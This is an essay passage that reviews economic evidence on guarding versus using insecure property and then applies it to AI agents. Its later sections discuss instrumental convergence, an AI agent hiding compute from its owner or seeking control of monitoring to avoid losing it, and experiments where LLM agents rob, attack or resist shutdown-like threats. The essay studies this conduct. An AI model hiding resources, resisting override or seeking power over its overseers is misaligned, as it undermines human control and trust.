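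Wealth defense reflects an individual owner's decision more closely than guard labor does, but it doesn't show that the owner consumed less to pay for it. In 2005, Citigroup told its wealthy clients that spending by the very rich drove the US economy, and in the same report warned them that taxes might rise. People that rich can afford lawyers without giving up luxuries. Winters also counts a tax passed by a legislature as a threat to property. But owners can plan for such a tax much more easily than for a raid, and part of the revenue pays for the courts and police who protect them.

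Hägel (2012), in *Billionaires*, objects that looking only at wealth defense may oversimplify how rich people use their influence and underestimate it. Someone who finances a campaign may want to change society or to become richer. The same payment to a lobbyist can protect a fortune or enlarge it, so spending on influence doesn't reliably show how threatened an owner feels.

Winters's theory predicts that oligarchs will arm themselves if the state stops protecting their property (Balkinization, *Winters on Oligarchy*, 2011). Medieval castles are consistent with this, but their builders had never been able to rely on state protection, so they can't show how owners respond to losing it.

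## What do people and firms do when their property becomes more or less secure?

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which some owners became more secure while similar owners did not. If the safer owners stop guarding and take jobs elsewhere, guarding was one of their responses to insecurity. If they plant more, insecurity had been discouraging investment, and if they wait longer to harvest, it had been leading them to harvest early.

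### Land titles in Peru

In 1997, about a quarter of Peru's urban population lived in squatter settlements on the outskirts of cities, often on unused state land. Few squatters could get a legal title. According to one report, getting one took 207 steps at 48 government offices and an average of 43 months. A family without a title had reason to keep someone at home, because new squatters might look for plots that seemed abandoned. Alejandrina Matos Franco, who sold cassettes on the streets of Lima, told a magazine that her mother looked after the house while she worked.

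Between 1996 and 2003, the government gave titles to more than 1.2 million urban households, whether or not they had asked for them. The program reached some neighborhoods earlier than others, so Field (2004), in *Property Rights, Community Public Goods, and Household Time Allocation*, could compare squatters who had received titles with squatters still waiting. The early neighborhoods might have differed in other ways, such as having more jobs nearby. To allow for this, she also compared households in the early and late neighborhoods that had owned titles before the program began. Suppose that squatters in early neighborhoods worked eight hours more than squatters in late ones, and that long-standing owners in early neighborhoods worked three hours more than their counterparts in late ones. She would then attribute the remaining five hours to the title.

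Households with titles were 36 percent less likely to keep someone at home to protect the property and 48 percent less likely to run a business from home. They worked 17 percent more hours in total and were 38 percent more likely to take part in organized activities outside the home. In a 2003 draft of this research, Field estimated that untitled households spent an average of 13.4 hours a week maintaining their informal claims.

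Field (2007), in *Entitled to Work*, the published version of the labor study, also found that people worked substantially more hours and shifted from work at home to outside jobs. Adults also took over outside work from children. This can happen in her model because an untitled family may keep an adult at home and send a child out to earn money if adults are better at guarding the house.

These households responded to insecurity by guarding their plots. They could not easily have used the plots up faster, because they lived on them. Guarding should be easier for large families, because someone is likely to be at home anyway.

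A title may help a family borrow, and a loan could explain some of the extra work, but not why fewer families kept someone at home to guard the property. The 36 percent is a relative change, so the number of households that stopped guarding depends on how many were guarding before.

Nakasone (2011), in *The impact of land titling on labor allocation*, found a different effect on farms in a large titling program in rural Peru. A more secure farmer can spend less time guarding his land, which Nakasone calls the Field effect, but he also has more reason to improve it, which makes work there more productive. The productivity effect was much larger, so titled households spent more time working on their own farms.

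Besley and Ghatak's models predict both results. In the earlier farm example, cutting the threat from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces guard labor by more than two thirds but nearly doubles field labor, so the farmer spends more time on his land overall. The homeowner also guards less when the threat falls, but she has no other reason to spend more time at home, so her total time there falls.

Nakasone's design is weaker than Field's. He used *propensity score matching*, which compares titled households with untitled ones that seemed equally likely to get a title, based on their recorded characteristics. If more ambitious farmers were also more likely to get titles, and the data did not record ambition, they might have done some of the additional work without titles. The result held in a panel that surveyed households four times, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

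### Watchmen in Kenya

A land title changes how secure the land is, but also what its owner can sell or borrow against. Dyer wanted to change only the risk of theft, so he chose watchmen over fences. Building fences would have required settling each farm's boundaries, which would have strengthened the farmers' claims to the land.

Dyer's experiment included 585 farmers in 76 villages in Migori county. In randomly chosen villages, farmers could hire a Maasai watchman for six weeks at 250 shillings a week, about $2.50. He paid roughly 90 percent of the wage. The farmers knew about the offer by early July, in time to change what they planted in September, and coordinators checked that the watchmen were not doing farm work.

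No farmer in the sample had employed a watchman when the study began. In the villages with the subsidy, 87 percent hired one, compared with 15 percent elsewhere. Farmers offered a watchman were 39 percentage points less likely to say their farms had low security and 32 points less likely to report any theft. Dyer cautions that people who feel safer may also report less theft.

The farmers then described how their behavior had changed.

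| Reported behavior | Farmers not offered a watchman | Difference for farmers offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Started or expanded a crop because of better security | 18% | +14 points |
| Spent more time away from the farm than a year earlier | 16% | +12 points |
| Sold more crops away from the farm than a year earlier | 13% | +10 points |
| Bought farm assets | 19% | +12 points |
| Rented farm assets | 24% | −7 points |

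Insecurity had therefore kept farmers at home and away from some profitable crops. The farmers may have exaggerated the changes they reported to please the researchers, who had provided cheap watchmen. Measurements of land use give weaker support for this conclusion. Among farmers who grew crops that are easy to steal, those offered a watchman planted 0.167 more acres of those crops. Across all farmers, the increase was smaller and not statistically clear.

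Farmers offered a watchman produced about 15 percent more value per acre, although this estimate passes only a lenient statistical test. The gain was largest for crops that farmers had not expected thieves to take, especially cassava. Dyer's explanation is that a watchman frees a farmer to tend his cassava, which he would otherwise neglect while spending extra time around his tomatoes to deter thieves.

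This fits the farmers' reports that they had more time, but Dyer did not measure how many hours they spent on each crop. The data are also consistent with the watchmen having helped both kinds of crop equally. If the explanation is right, counting only stolen or abandoned crops would understate the losses from insecurity.

Farmers would still have lost money by hiring a watchman at the full price. An extra 5,000 shillings an acre on an average farm of 2.1 acres comes to about 10,700 shillings. Adjusting for farmers who declined the offer, and for those in the other villages who hired watchmen anyway, raises this to about 15,000. A watchman cost 14,200 shillings in wages and about 3,000 in transport. Dyer concludes that hiring would break even only if farmers placed an implausibly high value on benefits other than money.

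The guarding did not appear to make others less safe. Other farmers in the same villages felt more secure, and Dyer found no sign that thieves had moved to nearby villages, though he could have detected only a large shift. Farmers offered a watchman were half as likely to have disputes with neighbors about interference on their farms. Farmers often do not know who stole their crops, so fewer thefts may also mean fewer false suspicions.

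### What firms spend on protection

In *Predation, protection, and productivity*, Besley and Mueller (2017) examined how much firms pay for security, using World Bank interviews with the managers and owners of more than 155,000 firms in 144 countries. On average, firms spent 1.7 percent of their sales on security and lost 0.8 percent to theft, robbery, vandalism and arson. In the year covered, 62 percent paid for security and 20 percent reported a loss. Of the firms asked about their main obstacle to doing business, only 4 percent named crime.

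To estimate what this costs in output, Besley and Mueller assume that each firm hires guards until another guard is worth as much to it as another productive worker. The share of its workforce that guards is then

σ / (σ + α),

where σ is the share of sales spent on security and α measures how strongly output depends on labor. With σ at 0.017 and α at 0.66, a firm with 100 workers employs about 2.5 of them as guards. The other 97.5 produce 1.7 percent less than all 100 would. Crime takes another 0.8 percent, which brings the firm's total loss to about 2.4 percent.

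If criminals steal goods and use them, society as a whole loses only what the guards could have produced in other work. Besley and Mueller estimate an average loss of 2.4 percent if crime destroys the goods and 1.6 percent if it only transfers them, so protection accounts for about two thirds of the larger loss. With Thiemo Fetzer, they also estimated that Somali piracy cost the shipping industry far more than the pirates received in ransoms, partly because shipowners hired armed guards.

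Firms tend to spend more on security in countries where they lose more to crime. The same holds among firms in the same location, industry and year. A firm that faces more thieves has more reason to hire guards and may still lose more, so this pattern does not mean that guards are useless. It also does not show what a particular firm would do if the threat fell, because nobody assigned the threats at random.

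Besley and Mueller used their model to estimate what would happen if other countries protected firms as China did. They divided each country's firms into 50 groups by productivity and assigned each group the protection conditions of the matching Chinese group. The estimated output of Cambodian firms rose by 3.4 percent, almost all of it because workers moved from guarding to production. In Mexico, output rose by 3.5 percent, but about two thirds of the gain came from lower losses to crime. Large Mexican firms were much less well protected than small ones, while in China protection hardly varied with size.

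Firms also invested less when they were less protected. Among firms that bought any fixed assets, protection that was higher by a typical amount on the model's measure was associated with nearly 12 percent more spending on them. Managers may also put in less effort if thieves will take part of the firm's gains. Besley and Mueller did not measure effort, but when they added to the model an assumption about how managers respond, the average estimated loss doubled from 2.6 to 5.2 percent.

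The simplest conflict model, which has no police or courts, predicts that firms will spend half of their resources on protection. Even in badly affected countries, the surveyed firms spent far less. The survey excluded farms, small informal firms and businesses that never opened because of crime, so its figures cannot be applied to an entire economy.

### Why owners cut forests sooner but pump oil more slowly

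Unlike most of the firms and households described so far, owners of natural resources can profit by using up their property. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (2000) compared how countries with different levels of political risk used their forests and oil. They built an index of ownership security from the relationship between national investment rates and political conditions, such as the type of government and the amount of political violence. Greater ownership risk was associated with less forest cover but slower oil extraction.

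The difference depends on how much an owner must invest before she can use the resource. Suppose an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 has a forest worth 100 if she cuts it now and 120 if she cuts it a year from now. If the forest is secure, waiting is worth 114, so she waits. If she has only a 60 percent chance of keeping it, waiting is worth about 68, so she cuts it now.

Now suppose she has an undeveloped oil field. A well costs 50 to drill and will produce oil worth 30 in each of the next three years. If the field is secure, the oil is worth about 81 to her today, so she drills. If she has only a 60 percent chance each year of keeping the field, the same odds that led her to cut the forest, the oil is worth only 32 and she leaves it in the ground.

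Bohn and Deacon's result and van der Ploeg's model, in which a threatened owner pumps faster, can both hold, because an owner can hurry to empty an existing well while refusing to drill another. National extraction will fall if the output lost from undrilled wells exceeds the output gained from faster pumping. Similarly, a threatened orchard owner may sell the trees for timber but will be reluctant to plant new ones.

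The country data give only indirect evidence about owners' reasons. For example, political violence can reduce investment by disrupting trade, even if nobody expects to lose property. Forest cover may also fall because a weak government fails to stop outsiders from logging illegally, not because owners hurry to cut their trees.

### Laboratory economies without courts

The effectiveness of arms is hard to measure in the field, but researchers can set it in an experiment. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) did this in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* to test the paradox of power. They paired participants with unequal resources, and each participant divided their resources between adding to a joint product and fighting over it.

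The theory predicts that poorer participants will gain on richer ones only if an advantage in fighting effort is not too decisive. When conflict effectiveness, m, was 1, the two owners with 140 and 60 units each expected to end up with 50. If m is 4, equal arming would require 80 guns each, which is more than the poorer owner can make. She puts all 60 of her units into guns and expects to consume 19, while the richer owner puts in about 75 and expects to consume 46. The richer owner started with 2.3 times as much as the poorer one and ends up with about 2.5 times as much.

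The experiments broadly supported both predictions. Poorer participants improved their relative position when fighting effort was less decisive, and richer participants did so when it was more decisive.

Duffy and Kim (2005), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory*, let participants choose whether to produce or to prey on those who did. Producers also decided how much to spend on defense. In another version, a state set the level of defense for everyone. Behavior moved in the direction the theory predicted, and the state helped groups reach a more productive outcome.

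Neither experiment let participants consume their resources before anyone could take them. The results therefore support the models' account of how people divide resources between conflict and production but do not show whether people would rather guard their property or consume it.

### Power as a source of security

Some owners have more secure property because of who they are. *The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry, 2008) studies farmers in Akwapim, in southern Ghana, who restore the soil by leaving land fallow, or unplanted, for several years. But an idle plot may look as if nobody needs it, and local leaders may let someone else use it. Farmers whose hold on their land is insecure therefore have a reason to plant again before the soil has recovered.

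Goldstein and Udry found that people who held powerful positions in the local political hierarchy had more secure land rights, left their land fallow for longer, and had substantially higher output. Individual officeholders also invested more in those of their plots where their position made their rights more secure, a difference that general skill or patience would not explain.

Here power protects farmers' land, so they can leave it idle for longer. Less powerful farmers gave up part of their future harvests because they could not count on keeping idle land. But the findings do not show that farmers sought office because their land was insecure. Officeholders may have inherited their position or wanted it for other reasons, and the security may have been a side benefit. An officeholder who can influence who receives idle plots may also make his neighbors' land less secure.

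Field provides some evidence that people seek less of this kind of influence when the law protects them. In Peru's untitled settlements, neighborhood groups helped allocate and protect property. Households in titled communities were significantly less likely to participate in these groups, even though they spent more leisure time outside the home. More of them had also used the courts. Membership is a modest form of power, and the groups also provided other public services, so protection was probably not the only reason to join.

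Hiring guards can also give those guards power. Dyer compares the watchmen in Migori with the guards who preceded the Sicilian mafia, which Oriana Bandiera studied in 2003. Each Sicilian landowner had a reason to hire guards because thieves would otherwise turn to his unguarded land, but all the landowners would have been better off if none had hired them. Only a few groups offered protection in each area, which gave them considerable power even before they became an organized mafia. Dyer thinks this outcome is unlikely in Migori but does not rule out that guards there might eventually collude.

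## Why might an AI agent guard its resources rather than spend them?

An *AI agent*, meaning software that plans and acts toward a goal with little supervision, usually works with resources somebody has lent it, whereas the squatters in Peru and the farmers in Migori guarded things they wanted for themselves. The agent may still have to choose between using those resources now and protecting them for later.

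### What an agent can hold or spend

Suppose a firm gives an agent computing credit and asks it to translate an archive. The agent consumes the credit by running the translation, which turns the credit into progress toward its goal, and holds the credit by leaving it in the account. Money works the same way. Permissions, such as a database password, are different because using them doesn't use them up. An agent that may lose its access still has a reason to hurry, since it can copy or finish things while the password works.

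Computing time can't be stored, so an agent can save only a claim on future hours, such as credit or a reservation. It can protect that claim by paying for a more secure reservation, backing up its work, or persuading the firm to renew the budget. At the extreme, it could try to gain control over the people who might cut it off.

### Why almost any goal seems to favor resources

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. More energy, matter and time would help it play more games, as they would help with almost any other goal. Omohundro predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

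*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the argument to the loss of resources. A system of this kind would have reason to fortify itself by physical hardening and by storing its data redundantly. It would also have reason to permanently stop a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. The argument itself gives no reason to prefer harmless protection over violent protection.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with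 it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in 2021. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which does the same work as δ in the economic models. Its power in a state s is

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the expected value of [V(s) − R(s)],

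where R(s) is the reward for being in s now and V(s) is the total discounted reward from then on if the agent acts as well as possible. The expectation covers all the rewards the agent might turn out to have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can pick any one of three states and stay there has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three random draws.

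Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers all the options of another and some more, it gives at least as much power under most assignments of rewards to states. Actions that keep more options open also tend to be best. Shutdown leaves the agent a single option, so avoiding it is better under most reward assignments.

These theorems hold for both patient and impatient agents, but they concern options, not the accumulation of resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best plans tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. That conjecture is the most relevant to guarding and spending, but they offer little argument for it.

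Thorstad objects that an agent that avoids shutdown need not want control over anyone, and that "power" in the model means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to save the whales.

He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward assignments now favor going to Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, but then counting states no longer shows that the agent would avoid shutdown either.

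The remaining objection is the most serious one to using the theorems as predictions. The theorems rest on counting the ways to swap an agent's rewards among states, but nobody has shown that an agent could easily have ended up with the swapped rewards. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but it doesn't follow that a helpful person could easily have been a robber. The predictions depend on how training shapes an agent's goals, which the model leaves out.

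Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it answered no on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about agents with budgets to protect, because a good answer in a conversation doesn't show what a system will do when it can act.

### Does more power help whatever the goal is?

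In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result than Turner's. He considers only final outcomes, not the rewards collected along the way. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each plan produces a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

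Tarsney defines a *random agent* to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. It maximizes expected utility, but nobody knows which outcomes it values. He assumes that the agent is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, that no range of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He then asks how likely such an agent is to choose position A over position B under four definitions of "more power."

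| A gives more power than B if... | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely to choose A than B |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A would offer all of B's lotteries and others if some outcomes traded places | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A would extend B's range in every direction if some outcomes traded places | More likely to choose A than B |

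The second row is closest to the argument about resources. Money or compute that improves an agent's chances at whatever it attempts extends its range in every direction. Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization," because few resources help with every possible goal. Survival usually fits one of the first two rows, since a surviving agent can usually bring about the same outcome as if it were dead by doing nothing.

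An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one would be worth 0.8, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0.2. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is less than one third. For any goal, an improvement of the kind in the second row is worth some risk, though perhaps only a tiny one.

The results are much less informative about the choice between guarding and spending. An agent that spends a tenth of its credit on protection can do less tonight and probably more next week. Each position offers something the other doesn't, so the first two definitions can't be used to rank them. Tarsney expects almost all real choices to involve such tradeoffs.

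He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. His proof uses two positions that different kinds of agents rank in opposite ways. For example, both positions might have ten possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each.

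An easily pleased agent, which finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless, is certain of a perfect outcome in the first position but has a 92 percent chance of one in the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome, has an 11 percent chance of getting it in the first position and a 25 percent chance in the second. The easily pleased agent prefers the first position because it rules out the worthless outcome, while the other prefers the second because it makes the outcome it values more likely. Predicting which kind of power an agent will prefer requires knowing something about its goals.

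This problem shrinks as an agent gets close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position could be better, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

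He leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who spoke up, each has absolute power over the toppings. Among agents that want different things and won't defer, one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's. An agent might also be averse to seeking power, a possibility the model excludes.

### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

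In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he would probably fail. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since hoarding would delay the delivery.

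Gallow also assigns an agent's desires at random. He proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, those desires are as likely to favor one as the other. But resources are useful mainly because of later choices, and a one-off choice has none, so his results for sequences of choices are the better test. He finds some biases in those sequences, where the agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep its desires unchanged, and acts that may give it more choices later.

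In one of his examples, a different prize is available each day, and the game ends when the agent takes one. Suppose there are five prizes, and the value of each to the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent takes the first prize only if it is the best of the five, so it waits 80 percent of the time.

Gallow's prizes are secure, but we can add a risk of loss. If there is a 40 percent chance that somebody cancels the game on the first night, the agent waits only 48 percent of the time. If it can also give up a tenth of its later prize to cut that risk to 5 percent, it waits 68 percent of the time. A random agent's preference for keeping its options open therefore depends on whether those options are likely to remain available, and a way to protect them restores much of that preference.

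However, an agent biased toward having more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop and stay safe or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop, because playing may lead to further choices. Removing humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since humans create many of the decisions it faces. An action can also be more likely than another but still very unlikely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

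Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question how strong the desire for power would be. States seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps partly because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the basic argument is incomplete without an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, almost every resource promotes almost every goal, but many of those increases would be too small to act on.

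I think the skeptics are right that knowing only that an agent has goals doesn't tell us that it will sacrifice much or do much harm to others to protect its resources. But their arguments don't remove the incentive for particular agents in particular situations, and the economic models can show when it is strong.

### A compute budget that may disappear

Suppose the agent translating the archive has 1,000 hours of compute credit. If it starts tonight, it has to work from poor scans and will use all its credit to finish 600 pages. If it waits a week for clean scans, it can translate one page an hour. But other teams at the firm can claim unused credit, and there is a 45 percent chance that they will take all of it before the scans arrive. The firm allows the agent to spend 100 hours of credit to reserve the rest, which cuts that chance to 10 percent.

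If every page counts equally and a week's delay doesn't matter, the agent should reserve the credit and wait. The table gives the expected number of pages, weighted by δ when the agent is impatient.

| Situation | Finish the smaller job tonight | Wait without a reservation | Reserve, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 600 | 550 | 810 |
| Only pages finished this week count | 600 | 0 | 0 |
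| The reservation doesn't lower the risk | 600 | 550 | 495 |
| δ is 0.7 for a week's delay | 600 | 385 | 567 |
| The reservation costs 400 hours | 600 | 550 | 540 |

Any one of the four changes is enough to make the agent spend its credit immediately. With a fixed risk, though, this is true only if the smaller job is nearly as good as waiting. If the poor scans yielded only 500 pages, the agent should wait despite the risk.

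### Which agents meet the conditions?

An agent has more reason to guard its resources if its goal outlasts the current task. An agent that only has to deliver something tonight has no use for next week's credit. A goal can also end because someone changes it. If there is a one-third chance that the firm will give the agent a different task next week, the reserved credit is worth only 540 pages to its present goal, and the agent should start tonight. A possible change of goal lowers the value of saved credit in the same way a risk of expropriation does.

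Gallow's results suggest that an agent would often try to prevent the firm from changing its goal, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, an agent could allow the change without being irrational.

An agent can have holdings to guard without legally owning them. In the example, the credit belongs to the firm, but the agent gains from the reservation because it controls how the credit is used until the job ends. If unused credit expires at midnight or returns to the firm after each task, the agent can't build up a reserve.

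An agent's incentive to guard a resource depends partly on whether it can reduce the risk of losing it. In the example, the reservation is worth buying only if it raises the chance of keeping the credit to at least two thirds. An agent that can only run translations, and can't buy a reservation or message anyone, can't change the risk. The same agent with access to email and a payment account may be able to reduce it. The firm can therefore change the agent's incentive to guard the credit by changing its permissions, without changing its goal.

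The agent must be patient enough to wait a week, which requires a δ of at least 0.74 for that delay. Its δ can't simply be inferred from the discount factor used in training, because a trained system may weigh later results differently once deployed.

An agent also has more reason to protect a budget it can use for longer. Suppose another agent gets 100 hours of compute every day, translates a page an hour, and has a 20 percent chance each night of losing the budget for good. Using 40 hours on protection the first day cuts that chance to 5 percent. If the job lasts one day, protection reduces output from 100 pages to 60. Over three days, the two plans produce about the same output on average, 244 pages without protection and 245 with it. Over thirty days, the agent averages about 1,531 pages with protection and 499 without it.

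Protection is worthwhile only if it uses up less than it saves. The agent with 1,000 hours should give up at most 333 of them for its reservation. Protection can also take time, draw attention or damage something else the agent values, as robbing a bank would for Thorstad, and these drawbacks may matter more than the lost compute.

### Where the comparison with human owners is weak

A farmer can't be in two places, but a firm or an agent can easily copy software. Copying makes it easier to spread risk, but it doesn't add computing hours, so the budget is as scarce as before. Suppose the agent needs at least 500 pages from the clean scans and has no reservation. With all its credit in one account, it succeeds 55 percent of the time. If copies hold 500 hours each in two accounts with independent risks, at least one succeeds 80 percent of the time, though the average number of pages is the same.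 If another copy is sure to finish the job elsewhere, the agent has little reason to protect this budget.

In the earlier savings example, the owner both spent and guarded because each extra unit was worth less to her. An agent may instead value the thousandth page as much as the first. It then puts all its resources into whichever plan is even slightly better, so a small change in the risk can switch it from spending them all to protecting them all.

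Other goals have a threshold. If any 500 pages will do, the agent can be certain of success tonight and has no reason to wait. If it needs 800, starting tonight is useless, and the reservation gives it a 90 percent chance of success. Even with a modest goal, an agent that cares about being certain may still hold resources, because it can use spare compute to check its work again.

The largest difference between an AI agent and a farmer is that whoever is most able to take the agent's resources usually owns them. A firm that withdraws its own credit is entitled to it, unlike a thief who takes a farmer's vanilla. If the agent's goal is to serve the firm, it may lose nothing when the firm moves the credit to a better use. The withdrawal also gives the agent evidence about what the firm wants.

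*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a setback for any agent with a goal of its own, whatever that goal is. In reply to Gallow, it argues that this conclusion doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. It concedes that an argument can't predict behavior if it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. An agent's other reasons might easily outweigh a small incentive to avoid override.

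Like thieves, the firm can respond to protection. Suppose the firm itself may withdraw the credit, and the agent could hide a reserve at the same cost and with the same effect as the reservation. If the firm has more than about a 26 percent chance of finding the reserve and taking everything, the agent does better to finish the smaller job tonight. Control over the firm's monitoring would lower that chance, so an agent that starts by hiding credit may gain a reason to seek power over its owner.

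But openness can be the better choice by the same arithmetic. If spending 20 hours on an honest progress report gave the agent an 85 percent chance of keeping the credit, it could expect 833 pages. That is more than the hidden reserve would yield even if the firm never found it.

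## What have AI agents done when their resources or operation were threatened?

The archive example shows what an agent would gain by protecting its compute credit, but real agents may not act on such calculations. Researchers have tested agents in small simulated worlds where others could take their food, energy or factories. They have also told agents that someone was about to replace them or switch them off, which threatens the agent itself rather than its resources.

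AI agents learned to guard objects as early as 2019, in games of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues ran at OpenAI. The researchers rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. After many millions of games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking the boxes in place. When seekers began using ramps to climb over the walls, the hiders learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them. Nobody programmed these tactics, so training alone can produce fortification. But the hiders had no other use for the boxes, so they gave up nothing by locking them.

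### A village with robbers

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated a village much closer to the farmer's problem. Its nine agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo language model. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, propose a trade, rob another agent or make a gift.

A robbed agent could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and could take its food or land at will, but was supposed to protect it from other robbers. An agent that conceded was therefore trading property for protection, much like a merchant who turns to a mafia.

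In all four initial runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. The table gives averages over 85 runs, including many in which the researchers changed the settings.

| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Dai and colleagues compare this with the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Before the agents had a ruler, victims tried to defend what they had in about four out of five robberies.

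The prompts explain much of this behavior. Each agent read that it was self-centered and had no ethical restraints, that robbery often brings more food and higher status, and that farming brings no status. A robbed agent also read that conceding made sense only after many defeats by the same robber. An agent that followed these instructions would fight, lose several times and then submit. The rules also guaranteed part of the later peace, because subordinates could not resist their superior.

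Hunger is a poor explanation for the robberies, because ten units of land yield an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent eats. Strength had little effect on who won, so a run of defeats was largely bad luck. Under the paper's formula, an agent one standard deviation stronger than average beats one that is one standard deviation weaker than average only 60 percent of the time.

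The researchers' variations also suggest that the prompt and the model's settings affected how the agents behaved. When agents could remember only the previous day, a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, compared with 21 days in the run the paper describes in detail. This makes sense if agents concede because they remember losing. When the researchers limited the model to its more probable answers, the agents did nothing but rob and resist. The same threat could thus lead to peace or endless fighting, depending on how random the model's answers were.

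### Attacks without an instruction to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid modeled on *Sugarscape*, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. In the prompt, they listed the possible actions and warned each agent that it would die if its energy ran out, but did not tell it to survive. Agents could give energy to others, or attack and kill them to take their energy.

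In the harshest test, two neighboring agents had 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy in the world. An agent that stayed still lost 1 unit per step. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 percent of trials.

An attack could bring in energy and also remove a neighbor who might attack first. The agents had no other way to guard their energy, so the test can't show whether they attacked to take energy or to protect their own. The prompt also didn't list attacking as using energy, so an agent did not have to give up consumption to fight.

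Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. But they prompted each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" and gave it a line for naming a target at every step. A model continuing a story about starving creatures might produce the same attacks. The researchers did check whether the word "kill" caused the attacks, and found similar behavior without it.

Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 percent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. They take the drop in GPT-4o's rate as a sign that its earlier aggression was not just strategic play. I think the drop fits role-play at least as well, because the added sentence changed the story but not how much energy the agent needed.

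The samples are also small. The paper doesn't state how many trials each model had, but the percentages fit six per condition. With six trials, a drop from five attacks to one would happen about 8 percent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed a lethal poison zone, four models complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The agents that held back may have been preserving themselves, or they may have read "you will die soon" as a warning from the user to stay out.

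In a run where no agent could attack another, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced as soon as they had the roughly 150 units of energy required, but a substantial minority first saved up much larger reserves. A large reserve is therefore not by itself evidence that an agent is worried about theft.

### Building arms or industry

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the guns-and-butter models. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini played a game of up to 40 turns. Each began with 15 units of industry and 5 of arms, and used its industry to build more of either. Both could also deplete a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out.

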